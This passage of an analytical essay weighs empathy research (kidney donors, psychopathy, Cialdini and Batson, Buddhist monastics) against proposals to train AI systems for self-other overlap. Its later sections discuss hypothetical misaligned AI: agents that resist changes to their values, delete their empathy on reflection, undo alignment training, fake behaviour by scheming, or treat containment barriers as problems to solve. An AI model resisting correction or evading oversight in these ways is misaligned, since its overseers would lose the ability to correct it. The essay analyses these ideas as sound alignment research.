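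Overlapping activity doesn't prove shared content. O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2019), in *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress*, therefore ran a test close to the one that would best reveal shared content in an artificial network. They trained a classifier to detect when a person's own thumb was under painful pressure, then used it to detect when that person was watching a stranger in pain. They also trained on watching and tested on feeling, and did the same for the fear people feel while waiting for pain.

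The 29 donors and 28 comparison participants first watched the stranger, then watched again after being told to imagine her feelings, and finally went through the procedure themselves. In several brain regions, including the insula, the classifier transferred better from participants' own experience to the stranger's in the donors than in the comparison group. The instruction to empathise removed this difference for pain but not for fear. Donors apparently share a stranger's pain without being asked, and ordinary people can share it about as much when asked.

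The donors didn't rate the stranger's pain higher, so they weren't simply better at noticing it. They needed more thumb pressure to reach the same level of pain, about 40 units compared with 26, but the difference in overlap remained when the researchers accounted for this.

The two studies used the same dataset, so the second isn't an independent confirmation. All the donors had already had the operation, which could have changed how they respond to other people's pain. Jarrett, who wrote about the 2018 study for the British Psychological Society, says the researchers accept that the findings may not apply to less exceptional people.

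At the other extreme, Berluti and colleagues (2020) studied members of the public who varied in psychopathic traits. People with more of these traits showed less similar patterns of brain activity in response to their own pain and to other people's. Their brains may represent the two more separately, or they may respond weakly to other people's pain, which would leave less of a pattern to match. The second explanation better fits the boys with psychopathic tendencies who cared less about their own feelings as well as their victims'.

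Carauleanu and colleagues cite both the donors and the findings on psychopathy as reasons to train AI systems for greater self-other overlap. The donor studies support only part of that idea. A classifier can work on both a person's own pain and someone else's even if that person always knows whose thumb is being pressed, and nothing in the results suggests that the donors were confused about whose it was. Training that shrinks every difference between self and other could therefore remove a distinction that the donors still make.

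Researchers dispute even the claim that felt and observed pain share content in the brain. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) concluded that the brain represents the two differently. *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain* (Li, Racey and colleagues, 2024) found that a pattern developed to detect physical pain could also detect when people were looking at pictures of painful events, but it treats the question as unresolved. A classifier might also pick up on alarm or attention, which any unpleasant sight can cause.

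In *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, people who say they physically feel others' pain had about the same overall level of brain activity as other people, but their patterns for their own pain and others' pain were more similar. This similarity seems to correspond to something people experience. Feeling others' pain may not make them more helpful, since someone who feels every injury she sees has a strong reason to look away.

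### Where the brain stores another person's gains

A brain could represent two people's pain in the same way but still value the two cases very differently. In 2015 Sul and colleagues studied value directly by scanning people as they learnt which choices would benefit themselves, another person or both. The lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the middle of the forehead, mainly tracked benefits to oneself, and the upper part mainly tracked benefits to the other person. The transition between the two parts was abrupt in selfish people and gradual in more generous people.

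This fits the idea that selfish people keep the two kinds of value further apart. But the upper and lower parts may not represent "other" and "self". In *An Agent Independent Axis for Executed and Modeled Choice*, 19 people considered choices from their own point of view and a partner's. The gradient in the same part of the brain depended on whether a person was making a choice or only working out what someone would choose. The study found no gradient for self and other.

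On that reading, a generous person's brain may process a stranger's gain more like her own because she is taking that gain into account when deciding what to do. The overlap in Sul's study would then be a sign of generosity rather than its cause.

More separation doesn't always accompany selfishness either. In *Social Observation Increases Functional Segregation between MPFC Subregions Predicting Prosocial Consumer Decisions*, people in a brain scanner could buy ethical products. Among those who knew they were being observed, people whose prefrontal subregions acted more separately bought more. This separation is between brain regions, not between values for self and other, so the finding doesn't contradict Sul's result. But it is a reason not to treat every kind of separation in the brain as a lack of concern.

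### Do people help because they feel at one with someone?

In 1997 Robert Cialdini and colleagues challenged Batson's interpretation of experiments like the one with Elaine. They argued that whatever makes people feel concern for someone also makes them see more of themselves in that person. If so, helping that person is partly a way of helping oneself. When Elaine was similar to them, the women in Batson's experiment might have helped her because she seemed like an extension of themselves.

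The researchers asked students to imagine a near-stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative in need. The students rated their concern, their willingness to help and their sense of oneness with the person. They rated oneness by choosing from pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees and by saying how far they would use the word "we" for the relationship. In three studies, concern predicted willingness to help, but no longer did once the analysis accounted for oneness.

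Batson and colleagues replied in the same journal issue with their own experiments, and concluded that merging didn't explain why empathy led people to help. Their instructions to empathise did raise self-rated overlap, as *Distinct effects of empathy on self–other processing* notes. Both sides therefore had evidence that concern and a sense of closeness increase together, but they disagreed about which one leads to helping.

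Cialdini's statistical result can't settle this, because a more accurate measure can hide the effect of a less accurate one. Suppose a single feeling causes people to help and correlates with helping at 0.6. A questionnaire on concern correlates with that feeling at 0.6, and the circles used to measure oneness correlate with it at 0.9. Concern alone then predicts helping with a weight of 0.36. When the analysis includes both measures, the weight on concern falls to about 0.10 and the weight on oneness is about 0.49, though both reflect the same feeling. In a modest sample, 0.10 would be hard to tell from zero.

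It is also unclear what the circles measure. A mother may choose the pair that overlaps almost completely for herself and her son without confusing his hunger with her own. Her choice probably reflects valuation, meaning how much his interests matter to her. On Cialdini's account, human helping depends on this sense of closeness, so an agent that stopped feeling it would help less. Batson's account allows concern to survive between people who see themselves as entirely separate.

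The 2026 experiment in *Distinct effects* tested for self-other merging without asking people to rate it. Lo and colleagues played 52 volunteers an interview with a student called Lin, who had lost both parents and given up hope of becoming a pilot to look after two younger siblings. Half were told to imagine Lin's feelings and half to stay detached. The volunteers then learnt to match a circle, a square and a triangle with "self", "Lin" and "host" (the interviewer).

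People usually do best with the shape that stands for themselves. Those who had empathised were better at telling all three shapes apart, and a late brain response differed more between "self" and "Lin", which both suggest a sharper distinction between self and other. But they were also less biased towards accepting matches that involved themselves, and their speed advantage for the "self" shape was smaller, which suggests that self and other were merging.

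Both effects could be real, since they involve different steps between seeing a shape and pressing a key. However, the merging extended to the host, whom participants had not been asked to empathise with, so it may not have been specific to Lin. The effect on the brain response was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.047) in a study with many measures.

### How sharing and distinction can both help

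Most of these findings are compatible if sharing, ownership information and valuation do different jobs. A simple model makes this easier to see. Let s be how strongly an onlooker shares another person's pain, a the fraction of that feeling that she correctly attributes to the other person, and v how much she values the other person's interests. Then

concern = v × s × a

distress = s × (1 − a)

| Onlooker | Sharing (s) | Correct attribution (a) | Valuation (v) | Concern | Distress |
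|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Worse ownership information | 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 7 |
| Better ownership information | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Better ownership information, more separate content | 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Better ownership information, more separate valuation | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The stimulation experiments mostly lowered *a*, and the training experiments tried to raise it. The kidney donors seem to have a high *s* and perhaps a high *v*. Sul's results are about *v*, if the prefrontal gradient concerns self and other at all. Because the three quantities multiply, concern can increase with overlap in one study and with distinction in another.

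Under the model, training might also work better on people who share more strongly. Raising a from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 1.5 to a person's concern if s is 10, but only 0.6 if s is 4. Researchers could test this by scanning people as O'Connell did, then training them to resist imitation. If the training helped people with little overlap as much as those with a lot, that would count against the model.

Studies that infer one quantity from another can't test it. *I understand your pain but I do not feel it* suggests that highly narcissistic people have a sharper self-other distinction, because they understand others' feelings but share them less. But a low s with an ordinary a would produce the same result. To separate the two, researchers could use Silani's fur-and-slime test to see whether narcissistic people project less than others do.

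The model leaves out concern that doesn't begin with a shared feeling, such as that of someone who donates to famine relief after reading a table of figures. It also treats v as fixed, contrary to the erosion claim. Byrnes argues that a reward model will use better ownership information to lower v over time, as it learns that other people's pain doesn't harm it. A few minutes of finger exercises or magnetic pulses can change a, but are probably too brief to show what years of learning do to v.

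Growing up is a longer test of whether this distinction weakens empathy. Children gradually project their feelings onto others less, and they see many injuries that don't hurt them, yet most adults still care when someone else is hurt. So knowing more accurately whose feelings are whose doesn't by itself stop people from caring about others. But Byrnes expects this too, because he thinks evolved circuits keep rewarding people for their friends' happiness. A child without such circuits would be a fairer comparison for an artificial agent, but psychologists have no way to find one.

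## Would an agent that examines its own values keep its empathy?

Most adults who ask themselves why they care about other people go on caring, whatever answer they reach. But a woman who decides that her sympathy for strangers is an accident of her upbringing can't simply delete it, while a program that could rewrite its own code might be able to delete its empathy. Even if that empathy survived training, the program might remove it after thinking about it.

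Soares expects an AI to lose most of its kindness when it examines its own values. He thinks training leaves an AI with a collection of rough goals that happened to go along with reward, and that some of these goals will conflict. An AI that can reflect will notice the conflicts and resolve them, possibly at the expense of its kindness.

### Kindness that depends on a camera

*Niceness is unnatural* gives the example of an AI that discovers it is kind only while a smiling person is in front of its camera. People are inconsistent in a similar way, since many who would rescue a child drowning in front of them do little for children far away. Someone who notices this may decide to do more for distant children, whereas the AI might stop being kind to the person it can see.

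In another example, an AI is kind when it thinks about particular people but recommends ruthless strategies when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. It decides that the theory is right and replaces its kindness with other tools meant to serve the same purpose. These tools would protect people only in the situations they covered.

Soares admits that each example is implausible by itself. He uses them to argue that small differences in how an agent resolves its conflicts can greatly change how it ends up behaving. To see how, suppose an agent gives a weight of 1 to the interests of the 1,000 people it has met and 0 to everyone else's, but wants to give everyone the same weight.

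| How the agent settles the conflict | Weight it then gives everyone |
|---|---|
| Treats everyone like the people it has met | 1 |
| Treats everyone like the people it hasn't met | 0 |
| Averages over all 8 billion people alive | about 0.0000001 |
| Averages over its past decisions, nine in ten of which it made face to face | 0.9 |

All four methods produce a consistent agent, so wanting consistency doesn't give the agent a reason to choose one over another. Even the two methods that take an average give nearly opposite results.

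One commenter on Soares's post argued that an agent whose final values are changing must be doing more than removing inefficiencies, and asked what decides which of the possible consistent outcomes it reaches. Soares doesn't say, so his argument supports uncertainty about the outcome better than it supports the prediction that kindness will be "shredded". His human examples also go in both directions. A man who enjoys sneering at his opponents has a slight doubt about it, and after enough thought he acts on the doubt and stops. Other people read some philosophy and commit themselves to nihilism.

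An agent could also leave the conflict alone, as most people do, but if it cares only about people it can see, it will sometimes work against itself. Before a visitor arrives, it gives his interests no weight, so it has a reason to cover its camera and avoid using any resources on him. Once it has seen him, it cares about him and is glad that the camera was on.

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Sharon Street. A woman called Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, though she minds pain as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. To save a little money on anaesthetic, she books a painful operation for a Tuesday. She knows she will want to cancel it that morning, so she has to plot against her later self, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital.

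An agent in this position has a good reason to make its values consistent, but the values it settles on may depend on when it edits itself. It will probably drop its concern for visitors if it edits itself while alone and thinking about game theory, but it may extend that concern to everybody if it does so while looking at a visitor.

### What an agent would protect

Another commenter replied that an agent won't willingly give up concern for others if it already values them for their own sake and approves of doing so. It will try to avoid any change to its values it expects to remove that concern.

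This applies an older argument about goals in general. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions, which score how desirable outcomes are, from modification. An agent judges a proposed change by its current goals, and a future self with different goals will usually do worse at achieving them. In a 2008 talk about the paper (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The original agent would have wanted to prevent this change.

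The same reasoning applies to an agent with no empathy. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a robot that wants only to win chess games resists a change that would make it value draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. For the same reason, it would presumably resist engineers who tried to make it care about people. If designers want an agent to protect its empathy, they have to make sure it has empathy before it can defend its goals.

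The arguments from Soares and Omohundro seem to contradict each other, but they may describe different stages. Omohundro expects a system to begin by working out what its goals are, because its makers may have buried them in a complicated algorithm. At that stage, it hasn't decided which of its tendencies are goals and which are faults. Omohundro also expects systems to remove any irrationality they find in themselves. An agent would therefore protect its empathy if it considered empathy a goal, but correct it if it considered empathy an error in its reward model.

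Whether an agent would delete its empathy can depend on the standard it uses to judge the change, not just on how empathetic it is. Suppose an agent gives another person's good 0.3 of the weight of its own, and can do her 40 units of good by giving up 10 of its own. By its present values, helping is worth 0.3 × 40 − 10 = 2, so it helps. Now it considers deleting its concern for her, after which it would no longer help. If it judges the deletion by its present values, it expects to save 10 and lose 12, so it refuses. If the same agent counts only the reward it will receive itself, it expects to save 10 and lose nothing, so it accepts.

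Weaker concern isn't necessarily more likely to be deleted. With a weight of 0.1, the agent wouldn't have helped her anyway, so it would gain nothing here by deleting the weight.

Spillover is the kind of empathy an agent is most likely to regard as an error, because it wrongly predicts the agent's own reward. An agent that used its reward model only to predict rewards would correct spillover as readily as any other wrong prediction. But an agent can also act on its learnt values without taking reward as its goal. The man who refused to vaporise the aliens didn't ask whether his horror accurately predicted his reward, and the idea of deleting that horror would probably horrify him too.

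Learning where a feeling came from doesn't settle whether to keep it. A woman with a phobia may know that spiders are harmless and want a therapist to remove her fear, because she wants to be able to go into her cellar and the fear protects nothing she cares about. A mother may know that hormones helped to create her love for her son and not want to lose it, because she values him and the history of her love gives her no reason to stop. An agent that learnt that its empathy began as a mistaken forecast could react either way, depending on what else it valued.

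The commenter who made the point about endorsement thought Soares might mean the period when an AI has partly absorbed a value but does not yet approve of it. He agreed that it is hard to make a value influence the AI's reflection strongly enough for the value to survive. Another commenter would keep the AI in a secure environment during this period and let it suggest changes to its design, which people would examine before trying any. Omohundro is doubtful about such barriers because he expects a capable system to treat anything that blocks a useful change as a problem to solve.

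He also lists exceptions to goal protection, two of which could affect empathy. If storing part of a utility function takes a lot of resources, an agent might delete a part it never expects to use. An agent that expected to deal only with machines might therefore remove its concern for humans, though Omohundro considers this case unlikely. An agent might also add a desire for revenge to its values and let others see it, because an enemy who knows the agent will retaliate is less likely to attack.

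This second kind of change could even come from concern for others. Suppose an agent pays ransoms because it cares about hostages. It might make itself unable to pay, so that nobody has a reason to take hostages in future. Someone who saw it refuse to pay might think it had lost its empathy.

### Could an agent undo its overlap training?

Commenters on *Foom & Doom 2*, a post predicting that future AI will be callous unless there is a conceptual breakthrough, applied the argument from reflection to training that increases self-other overlap. One pointed out that a very capable AI will know it isn't the same as other people. It might keep the habits from that training or deliberately undo them.

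Another commenter objected that this seemed to be an argument against every method of aligning an AI that can modify itself. The first commenter agreed that the point was general but denied that it made alignment impossible. He saw it as another difficulty that designers would have to plan for separately. They also discussed whether overlap training has an advantage because it doesn't reward outward behaviour, which a scheming AI could fake. The first commenter replied that scheming lets an AI hide its goals, whereas reflection might change them.

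The argument is general, but it may be a bigger problem for some methods than for others. If overlap training makes a model honest with Bob only by making it process his situation as if it were its own, that honesty depends on the model confusing itself with him. An agent that wants accurate beliefs has a reason to correct this confusion even if it has nothing against Bob, so reflection is especially likely to undo the training. If the training instead makes the model care about Bob's interests, the model can correct any confusion and still be honest with him. Once it knows exactly who Bob is, it would need a reason other than accuracy to change.

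### Is the boundary between people a fact that reflection must respect?

An agent that learns exactly where it ends and others begin still has to decide whether that boundary should affect what it does. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about this. Henry Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that common sense takes the distinction between any two individuals to be "real and fundamental". He couldn't see how to prove that it isn't also fundamental to what a person ultimately has reason to pursue.

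But Sidgwick didn't conclude that selfishness is the only rational policy. The index to his 1907 edition lists the harmony of egoism and utilitarianism (the pursuit of everybody's happiness) as something that reason requires but experience can't demonstrate. If he is right, an agent that reflected perfectly could either remain an egoist or give weight to everyone's good without making any mistake in its reasoning, so reflection alone wouldn't decide the matter.

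Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), accepts that people are separate but argues that they still have reason to care about one another. He begins with prudence. A man who knows he will have toothache next week has a reason to see a dentist now, even if nothing hurts yet. Nagel thinks the man can recognise this reason because he sees the present as one time among others that are equally real. In the same way, a woman can see herself as one person among others who are equally real. If her burnt hand gives people a reason to turn on the cold tap, then anybody else's burnt hand gives them the same reason.

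Nagel's argument depends on self-other distinction, since a person has to recognise other people before she can recognise that they are as real as she is. It doesn't require self-other overlap, because a man whose models of himself and of others shared no content could still follow the argument and decide that other people's burns matter as much as his own, even if he felt nothing when he saw one.

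Concern based on Nagel's argument would also be safe from the prediction errors that Byrnes describes. The woman isn't predicting that someone else's relief will feel good to her, so she has no prediction that experience could correct.

An egoist can reply that everybody has a reason to look after their own burns and nobody else's. This doesn't deny that others are real, and it isn't obviously inconsistent. It is also unclear why Nagel's argument would motivate an agent like the chess robot, which chooses actions only by how many games they will win. The robot could fully understand the argument, and even use it to predict what philosophers will say, without changing its goal. Nagel offers a reason for concern to agents that already care about having good reasons for what they do.

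In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit questions the boundary between self and others. He argues that a person's survival consists only of physical and psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character, and that many of these weaken over time. On this view, nothing beyond these connections makes a woman of eighty the same person as the girl of eight she remembers being.

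This view helps to answer a standard objection to arguments like Nagel's. The objection, as Petersen explains it, is that a person who sacrifices something for her future self receives the benefit later, while one who sacrifices something for a stranger gets nothing back. But if her connection to her future self is only a matter of degree, her compensation is too. Parfit wrote that after accepting this view, he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about the lives of others.

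But caring less about one's own future is different from caring more about other people. Suppose a woman can give up six months of her life so that a stranger lives longer. She weights each month of her own future by k and each month of the stranger's by o, so she makes the sacrifice if the stranger gains more than 6k/o months. With k = 1 and o = 0.1, the stranger has to gain more than 60 months. If Parfit persuades her to halve k, the threshold falls to 30 months, though she cares about the stranger no more than before. If o is zero, lowering k will never give her a reason to help.

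### A program with many copies

Petersen thinks the boundary would be even weaker for software. He starts by arguing that almost any useful goal is too complicated to write down in advance. An AI that makes paperclips, for example, has to know whether a clip too small to hold paper counts. It must therefore learn its goal by looking for the version that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.

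A coherent plan also has to treat the agent's future selves as partners, which Hortense failed to do. People can copy an AI, so it may find no important difference between a future self and a separate descendant that pursues the same goal. Petersen argues that its designers relate to it in much the same way, as earlier agents who passed on a purpose. Their intentions then help determine its goal, and are connected to the goals of other people. An AI that tried to make sense of all these goals together would be doing something close to ethical reasoning.

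Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligent AIs will automatically be ethical. His argument doesn't cover an AI with a goal simple enough to write down exactly, and he accepts that the whole chain of claims is less plausible than each part.

The step from descendants to designers seems the weakest. Two copies of an AI may share a goal that their designers don't, and the AI can recognize this difference even if the boundary between the copies is blurred. People know that natural selection gave them sexual desire because it led to children, but many use contraception without feeling that they have misunderstood what they want. An AI could likewise understand exactly why its designers wanted paperclips and still make far more than they wanted.

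His argument does show that better self-knowledge needn't make an agent feel more separate. A program that understood itself well might find that the idea of a single, lasting self doesn't fit it well. It is less clear whether this would make the program kinder.

### Monks who deny that there is a self

Many centuries before Parfit, Buddhist philosophers made a similar prediction. They taught that people fear death and put themselves first because they believe in a lasting self, and that seeing through this illusion should make them less afraid and more generous.

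Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018), in *Death and the Self*, tested this with Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India, lay Buddhists from Tibetan communities and Bhutan, Hindus, and mostly Christian or nonreligious Americans. They first asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would still be the same person in a week, a year and five years. The Americans averaged 78.7 and the monastics 6.1. All 60 monastics answered zero for five years ahead. The monastics also rejected the idea of an unchanging core self, and 95% said they used the absence of a lasting self to cope with the thought of death.

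The researchers then measured fear of death in a larger sample that included 300 monastics. The monastics averaged 5.74 out of 7 on questions about the destruction of the self, which their beliefs should have made harmless, while the other groups averaged between 3.04 and 3.63. Buddhist scholars, answering as a good Buddhist should, averaged 2.23. When the scale included other fears, such as what would happen to their families, the monastics weren't generally more afraid of death than most other groups.

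In the test of generosity, participants imagined they had a disease that would kill them in six months. They could take a dose of medicine that would give them six more months, or let a stranger with the same disease have it. They made this choice ten times, with the stranger's gain ranging from a month or less to more than five years.

| Group | Kept the medicine in all ten choices |
|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 72.1% |
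| Hindus | 34.3% |
| Non-religious Americans | 31.2% |
| American Christians | 25.7% |

This is very far from what the simple formula predicts. Suppose k is proportional to how connected people say they are to their future selves, and everyone cares equally about strangers. If a typical American gives up the medicine once the stranger would gain 60 months, a typical monastic would give it up for a gain of less than five. Most of the monastics refused even when the stranger would gain more than 60.

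Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monastics still strongly felt they were the same person over time, despite their beliefs. When people remember an event or imagine a future one, it seems to be happening to them. The researchers cite the autobiography of the Tibetan teacher Milarepa, who describes being overcome with grief when he found his mother's bones, and writes about it as something that happened to him.

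They also suggest why the monastics' fear might be greater than that of other groups. The monastics believed in life after death as much as the others did. But Buddhist teaching may have persuaded them that no self would continue into another life, while they still felt they had one in this life. Death would then seem to end the only self they felt they had. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers proposed it afterwards and didn't test it.

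The study can't show that the doctrine made anyone more selfish. The monastics differed from the other groups in many ways, and people who fear annihilation may be more attracted to monastic life. The choice about medicine was imaginary, and the monastics may have thought that their lives would do more good than a random stranger's. The researchers didn't give this task to lay Buddhists, who would have been a closer comparison. In earlier studies, Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols found that people who expected to change more over time gave more to others, which fits Parfit's prediction. The results for the monastics may therefore not apply to people in general.

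The study's results are still good evidence that sincerely denying the self doesn't reliably produce concern for others. Buddhist philosophers distinguish a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an instinctive attachment to the self that only long meditation can weaken. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators, so the researchers tested the effect of rejecting the belief much more than that of losing the attachment.

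In AI terms, the monastics' world models may have changed while their reward models stayed much the same. This might also explain why people who conclude that their sympathy is an accident usually remain sympathetic. An AI that could edit its own values might not have this gap between belief and motivation. It could stop favouring itself as soon as it decided that its separate self was an illusion, but it could also remove its empathy as soon as it decided that empathy was an error.

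Even then, an agent that stopped favouring itself wouldn't necessarily start to care about anybody else. The chess robot could accept that it had no lasting self and keep trying to win at chess, because its goal was never about a self.
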